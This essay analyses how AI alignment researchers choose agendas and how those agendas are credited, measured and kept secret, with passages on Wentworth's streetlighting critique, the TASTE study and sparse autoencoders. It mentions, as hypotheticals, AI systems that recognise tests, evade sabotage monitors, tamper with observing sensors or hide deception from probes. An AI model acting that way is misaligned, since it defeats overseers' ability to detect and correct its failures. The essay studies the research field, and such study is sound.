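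People inside companies still disagree, though. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling the WebGPT team that their honesty argument was bad. Public statements can also hide what staff believe. Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy group in 2018 said that the group steered researchers towards dismissing questions about existential risk as alarmism, and that changing this took months of internal argument.

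We can't tell from any of these stories whether researchers join a company because they like its agenda or come to like the agenda after a year among colleagues who believe in it. Surveying researchers before they join and again two years later would help to show which matters more, but nobody in these debates cites such a survey.

Access matters for some questions. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold the complete logs of how people use their models, the internal reports of failures and the data from the final stages of training. An outsider can't study how a frontier model changes during training unless its developer allows it. But access doesn't guarantee research, since the companies have published little about misinformation and persuasion despite having the best data on both.

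Much of the research companies do doesn't depend on special access either. Delaney and colleagues considered academia well suited to interpretability because researchers can improve its methods without the largest models. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment got one of their strongest results from a model anyone could download. Access explains even less about why agent foundations has so few people, since a mathematician studying idealised agents needs no model. The companies could hire more theorists, and OpenAI has chosen to fund theory outside the company.

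## Progress that cannot be checked

A company that trains a chatbot to be more helpful finds out within weeks whether users prefer the new version. Researchers who want to align systems much more capable than people can't test their methods this way, because those systems don't exist yet. Once one does, people might be unable to correct it after its first serious failure.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that most AI researchers need only one good demonstration, because they are trying to show that a system can do something. Alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something in any situation, including situations nobody thought to test. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes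 about 3,000 clean tests, and one in a million takes about three million. Even this works only if the tests resemble real use, and a model that can recognise a test breaks that assumption.

Aircraft designers have a similar burden of proof, and aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But they know most of the ways an aircraft can fail and have accident records to learn from. Navaie accepts that alignment researchers have neither that knowledge nor such records, and so doesn't propose a numerical target for them.

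### Results and contributions

Researchers can check a lot of alignment work. For example, they can measure whether a probe picks out a model's deceptive answers on a test set, or whether a training method makes a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), but they can't measure how much either result helps align later systems.

Researchers can sometimes verify a result without being able to check how much it contributes to alignment. Software can verify every step of a proof in agent foundations, which makes a theorem more certain than any experiment on a language model. But the theorem describes an idealised agent, and people can only guess how closely future AI systems will resemble it. A probe that detects deception in a current model has the same weakness, since a more capable model might represent deception differently or learn to hide it.

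Researchers also disagree about what would count as a contribution. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of a current model's attempts at sabotage. Researchers who expect future systems to be much like today's would consider this substantial progress, while those who expect future systems to outwit any monitor weaker than themselves would see almost none, even if they accepted the same results. The argument between Ngo and Marks over RLHF was largely of this kind. Both accept that RLHF made chatbots more useful, but they disagree about what that did for alignment.

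Experimenters therefore have an advantage over theorists that has little to do with rigour. They frequently produce checkable results, and employers and funders who can't measure a researcher's contribution can use those results as a proxy.

Even checkable results may get little outside checking. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. The sample was small, and only one person coded it. The true rate of checking is probably higher, because a paper can hardly cite a replication that comes out later. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations in some depth.

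### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

The best-known account of how this affects the field is John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, who favours theory, accuses most of the field of streetlighting, a term from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers do something similar and tries to explain why.

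The explanation uses two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows rather than what its overseers would believe. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises that she has no way to make progress on it, and leaves for technical governance. Bob chooses debate. After a few months he has modest but tangible results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

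This can happen without anyone being foolish or dishonest. Alice is right about her prospects, and the funders are right that Bob has produced more. But if the same thing happens to enough newcomers, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems. Wentworth grants that this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones, so the model can't show that Bob is wasting his time.

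The field loses little when Alice leaves, since she wasn't getting anywhere. It loses more when people leave who would eventually have succeeded. Suppose 100 people try a hard problem that two of them would solve within five years, and none of the 100 has results after six months. A funder who renews grants based on results will drop all of them, including the two who would have solved the problem.

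Wentworth thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and consults two prominent safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other's views could be read generously as allowing the company to race. The executive adopts the more permissive view as the company's official position, and an even more permissive version spreads among the staff.

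Wentworth argues that individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems, so selection doesn't explain everything. His example is Carol, who also studies latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to observe it. Some failures would then be undetectable, so nobody could learn from them or use them to train the system. She briefly wonders whether any method could work without trustworthy sensors, can't see where to start, and within seconds returns to something easier.

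He calls this "flinching away" and thinks the justifications come afterwards. Carol might say that the easier version is a useful step, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. He expects that if someone talked her out of one justification, she would soon find another.

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. In his account, most newcomers have come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks the clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who don't have enough technical knowledge to start on the core problems. He thinks that takes roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. At ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, he met people who did see ways to start. He would recruit more physicists and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field,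 so that their colleagues reward progress on the core problems.

### Replies to Wentworth

Forum members who later reviewed *The Field of AI Alignment* were divided. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, where extra work is likely to produce more progress. A problem ten times as important as another is still the worse choice if a year's work on it is a hundred times less likely to help. Alice's decision to leave is a good example of this, and Wentworth agrees she was right.

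This reply is strong if Bob's results contribute to the final goal. If they don't, his problem isn't tractable in the relevant sense, however many papers he writes. Wentworth and the reviewer disagree about whether such results contribute, which nobody can check. The reviewer probably has the stronger case for problems that no one knows how to begin. Wentworth's case is stronger for slow problems, where a few months of work can't show whether someone will eventually succeed.

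The same reviewer said that Wentworth got several verifiable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS scholars. The programme is selective, but mostly for the ability to run experiments, so its selectivity doesn't show how many scholars could make progress on the problem Alice failed to solve.

Another objection is that most work in any field is weak, often predictably and partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. On this view, Wentworth holds alignment to a standard that no science meets. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but the comparison with other sciences has limits. In chemistry, people who try to build on a bad result usually find that it fails, and good work gradually stands out. Alignment researchers can test claims about current models this way, but they have to wait to test claims about future systems.

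A second reviewer dismissed the essay as armchair psychology about why other people disagree with its author. This criticism seems right about the claim that researchers flinch from hard problems. If every reason for choosing an easier problem counts as a rationalisation, no answer a researcher gave could count against the theory. Offering researchers several years' pay without asking for results could help to settle the matter. If funding pressure keeps them on easier problems, many should move to harder ones. If they flinch, most should stay where they are, and longer grants wouldn't help.

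A third reviewer found much of the essay insightful, including the passages on flinching and recruitment, but doubted that researchers need to keep the whole problem in view. The reviewer argued that some do excellent work by following their curiosity and a well-developed sense of what is interesting, and would rather see alignment as a field that seeks deep scientific understanding than as an effort to solve a single problem. Researchers could then judge a finding partly by how much it explained about systems they can already study. Even the people around ILIAD, whom Wentworth had praised, were split over the essay.

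### Recognition in the credit example

The earlier example of shared credit gives an idea of how large these effects could be. In that example, approach A can work with probability 0.6 and approach B with probability 0.3, and 72 of the 100 researchers choose A.

Now suppose that people always recognise a success on A but recognise a success on B only with probability *q*, the recognition probability. They might dispute whether B's result matters, or accept it only after the researcher's grant has run out. A researcher's expected credit on B is then *q* times what it was, and people switch until

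0.6 × (1 − e^(−*n*/20)) / *n* = *q* × 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(100−*n*)/20)) / (100 − *n*).

With *q* = 0.5, the two sides are almost equal at *n* = 93. The left side is 0.6 × 0.990 / 93, or 0.0064, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.295 / 7, or 0.0063. So 93 people choose A and 7 choose B.

If *q* is low enough, nobody chooses B. When everyone works on A, each person can expect 0.6 × (1 − e^(−5)) / 100 = 0.00596 of a prize. Someone who moved to B alone could expect *q* × 0.3 × (1 − e^(−1/20)) = 0.0146*q*, which is less than 0.00596 when *q* is below about 0.41.

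| Recognition probability on B | On A | On B | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 28 | 0.810 |
| 0.75 | 81 | 19 | 0.774 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 7 | 0.683 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 0.596 |

The best split gave 0.830 expected successes, so the field loses 18% of them at *q* = 0.5, compared with 2.5% under full recognition. These figures count a success on B even if nobody recognises it. If unrecognised successes are useless because nobody adopts them, B is worth only half as much to the field. The best split is then about 64 to 36, and the loss at 93 to 7 falls to 9%.

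Crediting A with false successes has a similar effect. Suppose people recognise every success on B, but A appears to succeed with probability 0.9 when its true chance of success is 0.6. Then 85 people choose A. This may be the more realistic worry for agendas with good benchmarks, where a method can score well for reasons that won't hold in a more capable model.

Difficulty in recognising success changes the split between A and B only if it is greater for one than for the other. If successes on A were as hard to recognise as those on B, the split would return to 72 to 28. General doubt about whether alignment research is making progress therefore can't explain why researchers favour interpretability or evals over theory. People must find it easier to believe in success on some agendas than on others.

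### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some safety research can be harmful because of how company leaders and officials judge which problems are serious. Dai thinks they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved. Solving the legible problems can therefore clear the way for deployment while illegible ones remain, since leaders and officials may overlook problems that are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

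If leaders are waiting for a solution to a legible problem, anyone who solves it brings deployment forward. That leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which don't hold up deployment. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk. He thinks the most important work is making illegible problems legible, and that doing so would be almost as good as solving them.

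Dai gave few examples at first, because a reader who doesn't see the problem may reject the example. A later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the risks that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it. His examples of legible problems include a chatbot that helps terrorists build biological weapons.

Dai also expects illegible problems to have few researchers, since a problem that leaders can't see is often hard for researchers and funders to see too. As evidence, he cites a philosopher who considered several such problems important but found little interest in them among AI researchers. A sceptic in the discussion suspected that many had been neglected for good reason, and suggested that most of the philosophical questions could wait until someone had built a highly capable AI that accepted correction.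 Dai doubts that they can wait, partly because people could misuse their power over such a system.

The most common objection was that leaders deploy AI systems even when the problems are obvious. One commenter noted that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had shown that it carried a 20% chance of catastrophe.

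Suppose that solving a legible problem prevents harm worth *v* and brings deployment forward by *t* years. If each lost year would have been worth *r* to people working on illegible problems, the research does net harm only when *r* × *t* is greater than *v*. If leaders would have deployed on the same date without the research, *t* is zero and the research is useful. One commenter gave the example of a model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. The commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a system because its specification was poor, so improving the specification should reduce risk without bringing deployment forward.

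Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up deployment. The reasoning then still holds, but its conclusion is much narrower. A researcher would need to know which problems those are, and the objectors' examples suggest there may be few of them. Dai also discusses a defence of RLHF that he attributes to Paul Christiano, in which aligning current models is a prerequisite for aligning more capable ones. He would ask Christiano whether working on an even less legible problem would be safer and more valuable.

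A problem can be legible even when progress on it can't be checked. Most executives can understand the worry that a future system might resist correction, but they can't verify that a proposed remedy would work on that system, so they may deploy the system once the problem merely looks solved. The problems that are dangerous by Dai's argument therefore include some well-known ones with popular but untested solutions.

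### How well researchers judge proposals

Nobody has measured the recognition probability of different agendas. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide the closest evidence in *TASTE*, which tested how well people and AI models judge proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to 93 proposals researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. From these questions and some of their own, they generated 135 new proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of safety experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

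Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement with people outside the discussion was 49% afterwards. Agreement with outsiders reached 68% only for revised judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would fix many of these. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. These last two kinds of disagreement also make contributions to alignment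 hard to check.

Raters worked under difficult conditions, with about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and they sometimes judged work outside their own area. One model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been more alike in quality than those a funder receives. Every proposal was for an experiment, so the study didn't measure agreement about theory. Still, most fellowships and grants begin with someone reading proposals, and these raters couldn't reliably predict one another's preferences.

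To test AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked that proposal 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random picks would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so one score of 60% among 19 models wouldn't be very surprising even if they all picked at random.

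Some results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When two proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to.

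General ability doesn't seem to make a model agree with safety researchers. Baig and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The human comparison is less favourable to people than it looks. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of the project's researchers agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models did worse than pairs of people who had discussed the proposals. A more basic problem is that the score measures agreement with ten researchers, who could be wrong. A model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with their mistakes, and nobody can yet distinguish such a model from a bad one.

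### AI researchers and measurable failures

AI systems have had more success at research whose results a benchmark can check. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 as alignment researchers. Each agent tried to fix one measurable failure, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small open model. It searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, measured the result and tried again. To prevent an easy shortcut, the rules barred the agents from training the small model to copy their own behaviour or that of any stronger model.

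The agents found ways to mitigate these failures. A single chip could run up to 48 such training sessions a day, far more than a person could plan and interpret. Anthropic concedes in its summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging". The agents succeeded on the part of alignment research for which people had already built the measurements.

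Chen and colleagues regard these tasks as comparatively safe to automate, because the benchmark measures whether a remedy works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, where people may miss its errors. That danger remains if the benchmark is a poor measure of the real aim, but others can still repeat the test.

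Research judgement may follow the same pattern. The researcher in the TASTE discussion expected models to get much better by default at judging research whose results can be scored, because developers can easily build tests for this and train models on them. The researcher was unsure whether the skill would carry over to questions whose answers can't be scored.

Cheap AI labour could therefore widen the gap between agendas. In the credit example, suppose AI agents make each researcher on A ten times as productive and don't help with B, so that A's scale falls from 20 to 2. A few people can now nearly exhaust A, and the best split becomes 15 on A and 85 on B. But credit-seekers barely respond, because A's credit is still there to share. Even with full recognition, 73 of them choose A, and the loss compared with the best split rises from 2.5% to 8%. With a recognition probability of 0.5 on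 B, 94 choose A and the loss is 24%. Expected successes stay at about 0.68 despite the tenfold gain in productivity, because A already had nearly all the people it could use.

Two of the assumptions here may be too pessimistic. AI agents can help with some uncheckable agendas, for example by proving theorems for someone working on agent foundations, although a person would still have to decide which theorems matter. The example also assumes that people keep getting full credit for results their agents produce. If anyone can lower a model's sycophancy score over a weekend, conferences and employers will probably stop being impressed by it, and researchers will have less reason to concentrate on such problems.

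## Researchers who do not publish

Counts of papers and staff leave out some of the people who contribute to alignment research. Some organisations keep research secret because they fear it would help someone build dangerous AI, and companies also withhold results to protect their products. Independent researchers may share their ideas only in private documents and conversations. Mentors, engineers and research managers often work openly but are rarely listed as authors. These omissions affect how large each agenda looks and may also affect which agendas other researchers join.

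### Secrecy by policy

MIRI, which published the original agent foundations agenda in 2014, is the best-documented case. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Nate Soares announced that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Soares also introduced new projects that ran alongside agent foundations. Researchers were writing software to test their intuitions and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training. They wanted the alternative to produce systems that people could understand and align.

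Soares worried about helping other people build more capable AI, and used two examples from mathematics to explain why he couldn't rule this out. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. This tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, Soares thought it should publish them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

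Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet considered, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The evidence for this is testimony from the people who chose the policy, and nobody compared their output with and without it. Soares thought outsiders would lose little, since few of them wanted the results and many readers of MIRI's papers had misunderstood their purpose.

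MIRI expected that not publishing would make it harder to find and assess recruits, get feedback from other scientists and convince donors. It called these drawbacks "substantial", but could accept them in 2018 partly because its finances had improved. A new group without savings or a reputation could hardly have done the same.

Some work stayed private because writing it up took time. Soares had solved the original version of a problem in agent foundations about agents that build their own successors. He wrote that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't spending much time on papers.

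Conjecture, an alignment company, adopted a narrower policy in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which covered only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI. An infohazard is information that becomes dangerous if it spreads. Staff had to mark each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private one with named groups, such as another alignment organisation. Even the fact that Conjecture was using a published technique to train networks faster could count as hazardous.

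The company justified the lists with a calculation. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, 30 people all keep it with probability *p*³⁰. That is 74% when *p* is 0.99, 21% when *p* is 0.95, and 4% when *p* is 0.90.

Conjecture's rules made it easier to start a secret project than to make one public. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and the default answer was yes. Making it public required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Projects could therefore stay hidden after the original worry had passed. Conjecture also wanted only people who needed to know to learn how many secret projects existed, so a survey of its agendas would probably have missed some.

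Conjecture acknowledged that researchers work better when they can ask many people about their ideas, and that most ideas are useful mainly as "brain food" for others. One reader objected that Conjecture's policy described how to keep information secret but gave little help in deciding which information was dangerous. Anthropic has described a looser approach in which it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases.

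### Companies that hold back results

Safe Superintelligence is the most extreme current example. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 to build a safe AI system more capable than people, without the distraction of commercial products. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the company had raised more than $7 billion by July 2026 without releasing any notable models or research papers. A launch rumoured for August did not happen, and the forecaster FutureSearch found that no model had appeared by November 25. FutureSearch gave a 3% chance of any public release or announcement by the end of the year, and a 40% chance of none through 2028.

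Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that money pays for alignment research, or for which agenda. Safe Superintelligence may have a new alignment method, or it may mostly be doing capabilities research despite its name. Nvidia saw some of the research before investing, and SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia was impressed by the company's progress. But Nvidia also sells the company its computers, and a chipmaker's approval isn't evidence that a safety method works.

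Google DeepMind still publishes a lot but has become more selective. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its competitive position (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers delayed some papers by up to six months and blocked others that contained sensitive information about the company's Gemini models or unflattering comparisons with competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says researchers also reported that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These articles all summarise the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate one another.

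The reports concern AI research in general, and none of the three articles gives the number of safety papers affected. But red-teamers and people who build evals look for weaknesses in named models, which DeepMind reportedly preferred not to publish, while a theorem about debate reveals no such weaknesses. If the vetting works as the scientists described, counts of published papers will understate DeepMind's work on evals and red-teaming more than its work on theory.

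The chief executive of Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that makes AI for scientists, told The Next Web that other researchers would lose access to valuable work. The article also suggests that groups overshadowed by DeepMind's fame might now get more attention. A university alignment team might then find it slightly easier to get credit on a topic DeepMind also studies, but it might also spend a year on something DeepMind had already tried.

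### Private notes and unsigned work

Arb Research used only public information for its review, which excluded privately circulated documents and chat groups ("underground gdoc samizdat or Discords"). It says in *Methodology* that its figures are therefore off by an "additional unknown factor". The review has one heading for organisations that were active during the year but had no public technical safety output that the reviewers knew of, and another, "Graveyard", for inactive agendas. A count of papers would miss this distinction.

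Private exchanges can matter a great deal in science. One participant in the debate over Wentworth's essay pointed out that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500, though it isn't clear how many were about science. Another noted that both men went years without publishable results on their main question. These examples are encouraging for researchers who share their ideas without publishing them, but Darwin and Einstein are two of the most successful scientists in history, and many other people must have written letters for decades without discovering anything.

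Alignment researchers also do a lot of unpaid work on one another's drafts. Conjecture thanked eight people outside the company, including Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, for comments on its policy. Arb Research asked ten friends to read its draft, then 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. Someone who spends a day a week on this can improve many projects without adding to any agenda's output.

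The same is true of a manager who keeps a project on schedule. A mentor may be listed as an author on a fellow's paper, but a count of papers doesn't show how much the mentor did or what the fellow did later. Staff lists cover these people better, because they count an engineer or manager at a listed organisation the same as an author. Paper counts probably understate experimental agendas, because an evals team may need several people just to keep its software running, while an agent foundations researcher can work alone with a notebook. None of the four counts measures this work by agenda, so the size of the effect is a guess.

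### How hidden work changes the counts

Suppose that agenda *i* has a true share *s*ᵢ of the researchers and that a count can see a fraction *v*ᵢ of them. Its measured share is then

*m*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σⱼ *s*ⱼ*v*ⱼ.

If the same fraction of researchers publishes on every agenda, a count of published researchers gives the correct shares. Otherwise, the error depends on which agendas have a larger fraction who do not publish. Suppose a field has 60 people on one agenda and 40 on another. If half of those on the smaller agenda do not publish, the counts are 60 and 20, and the larger agenda appears to have 75% of the field. The sum of squared shares, the index of concentration used earlier, rises from 0.52 to 0.625. If instead half of those on the larger agenda do not publish, the counts are 30 and 40, and the smaller agenda appears to be the larger one.

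Both kinds of error probably occur in alignment. MIRI's secrecy and the exclusion of private documents mostly hide unconventional and theoretical work, which makes the field look more concentrated than it is. Company restrictions have the opposite effect because they hide work on large agendas. The engineers who do iterative alignment may be the biggest group whose work the public rarely sees.

Hidden theorists are unlikely to change the overall picture. Agent foundations would need another 74 hidden full-time researchers to match interpretability in the 2025 headcount, even with Anthropic left out and assuming interpretability had no hidden researchers of its own. That is more than seven times MIRI's whole staff. Secrecy could much more easily change the order of the small agendas, since four hidden theorists would put agent foundations ahead of AI control in the same count.

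### Joining, funding and repeating secret work

Newcomers can try interpretability at home before committing to it, but someone curious about MIRI's new projects in 2018 had to apply for a job without knowing the technical details. MIRI suggested that applicants judge by its older public work, because anyone who wasn't excited by that probably wouldn't like the new research either. This advice was reasonable, but it favoured people who already shared MIRI's tastes and would have discouraged someone who disliked the older work but might have improved the new research.

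Funders have a similar difficulty. In the forum debate over Wentworth's essay, one participant agreed that good work might look unimpressive for years, but saw no way to decide whom to fund in the meantime. In the credit example, the probability that outsiders recognize a secret success is close to zero. Safe Superintelligence shows that secrecy needn't stop a famous founder, who can present the work privately to a few investors. An unknown researcher would struggle to get funders to read a private document.

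Secrecy can also mislead people who want to work where they are most needed. In the earlier example, the best split of 100 researchers is 57 on approach A and 43 on approach B. Suppose 20 people work on B in secret, and the other 80 divide themselves as if they were the only researchers. Then 47 choose A and 33 choose B, which brings the total on B to 53, and the field loses about 1% of its expected successes.

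The opposite mistake causes a larger loss. If a private group has five people on B and outsiders believe it has 40, only 21 of the other 95 researchers work on B, for a true total of 26, and the loss is about 3%. A group with a big reputation and no publications could easily have this effect, because outsiders have no papers to show them how much it is doing.

MIRI and Conjecture both foresaw duplicated work. MIRI noted that the longer it kept a finding private, the more likely someone else was to discover it independently, and Conjecture listed avoiding redundant projects as a reason to share information. Neither gave an example, and examples would be hard to find while one group was still keeping its work secret. Some repetition is useful, because if two groups reach the same result without talking to each other, others have more reason to believe it.

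### When the leading group gives up

Soares wrote in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI had kept the technical details private, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the ideas were bad, the team had carried them out badly, or Soares and Yudkowsky had given up too early.

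MIRI announced a larger change in 2024, when its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) later described this as a pivot away from technical alignment research. But near the end of the year, a member of MIRI's communications team told Roko, a forum user, that some alignment work continued, "though much less than before".

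MIRI's reasons were mostly about time. It wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment soon enough, and more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development. It had no higher opinion of the alternatives to its own research, and Bourgon wrote that most of the field was avoiding the core difficulties. So someone who left agent foundations for interpretability because of MIRI's decision would be drawing a conclusion that MIRI didn't. A dissenting note to Bourgon's post, from inside the organisation, argued that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should hire more experimental researchers.

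Many people may have drawn that conclusion anyway. In the debate over Wentworth's essay, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote that MIRI had "essentially declared defeat", and that many people took this to mean every similar approach was doomed. The researcher added that MIRI's extreme pessimism reduced motivation, because people who thought MIRI might be right saw no point in planning for that case. This is one person's account of what others thought. The same comment attributed some of MIRI's troubles to its isolation, neglect of earlier research and poor organisation. If that is correct, MIRI's failure is weaker evidence against agent foundations than outsiders supposed. Another commenter, under Bourgon's post, predicted that the change would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

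The publication record doesn't clearly show such an effect. Silva counted slightly more agent foundations papers in 2025 than in 2020, although their share of the field collapsed. The 2026 genealogy of the field lists few events in agent foundations after 2021, which would fit a reaction to MIRI's December 2020 announcement. Its compiler instead attributes this to donors, who stopped finding abstract theory convincing once experiments on language models seemed to matter most. The announcement and the change in donors' views came at about the same time, so the counts can't separate their effects. Much of MIRI's earlier work on agent foundations was also public, including papers on decision theory and on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. People who abandoned the agenda could have examined that work, even if they couldn't see what had happened to the newer projects.

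### Whether to publish interpretability research

In 2023 alignment researchers argued about whether secrecy should extend to interpretability research, most of which they publish. One critic thought interpretability could help alignment a lot but expected it to help capabilities more, because capability advances are easier and more people are looking for them. The critic said that interpretability had already inspired more attempts to improve capabilities than to improve alignment, and proposed choosing narrower projects whose results would be useful mainly for alignment, and publishing only those results.

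One reply questioned whether publishing must help capabilities research more just because capabilities research is easier. It may be easy because many routes lead to progress, so one more adds little. Suppose each route has a 50% chance of working. The first route a researcher finds raises the chance that at least one works by 50 percentage points, but a sixth raises it by less than two, because five already give a 97% chance. If alignment has few routes, publishing could help it far more, even if many more capabilities researchers read the paper. The person who replied did not know which case was closer to reality, and also thought that broad research was more likely to help with problems nobody had yet noticed. Narrow projects can't easily do that, because their designers have to choose the problem first.

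Others valued publication as a way to recruit. One participant had found that many experienced academics considered mechanistic interpretability too ambitious, and hoped that published successes would persuade them to try it. If published successes do attract researchers, they are part of the reason interpretability became so large. The conference data are consistent with this. Most recent safety papers come from people with no visible link to a safety organisation, who can only take up agendas they can read about.

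The case for withholding is strongest for a result that would give competitors a specific, usable way to train more capable models. It is much weaker for negative results. A group that abandons an approach could often explain which assumption failed without revealing how to make AI more powerful, and outsiders could decide whether a different team should try again. MIRI's policy allowed sharing findings with other closed safety groups, and Conjecture's "private" category allowed something similar. Such sharing would reduce duplication among people who already know and trust one another, but a student choosing an agenda would still see only the public part of the field.

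## Whether researchers leave when results disappoint: sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

When MIRI gave up its secret projects, outsiders couldn't tell whether the ideas had failed. Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that split a model's internal activity into features people can label, is a better test of whether alignment researchers respond to evidence. Supporters and critics published their results as they went, and several teams publicly explained why they were changing direction.

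### How the method works and why it spread

At each layer, a language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. Researchers first tried to understand networks by checking what made each neuron respond, but this worked poorly. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. If so, studying neurons one at a time would reveal little.

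An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It turns an activation **x** into a much longer list **f** of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

**f** = σ(*W*₁**x** + **b**₁)

**x̂** = *W*₂**f** + **b**₂

Here σ sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offsets **b**₁ and **b**₂ to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in **f**).

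The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained SAEs with about 131,000 features for one layer of the company's open model Gemma 2. Researchers then collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and a person or another language model labels the feature. They can also increase the feature's activation and see how the model's behaviour changes. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, so an SAE might reveal something no one had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal.

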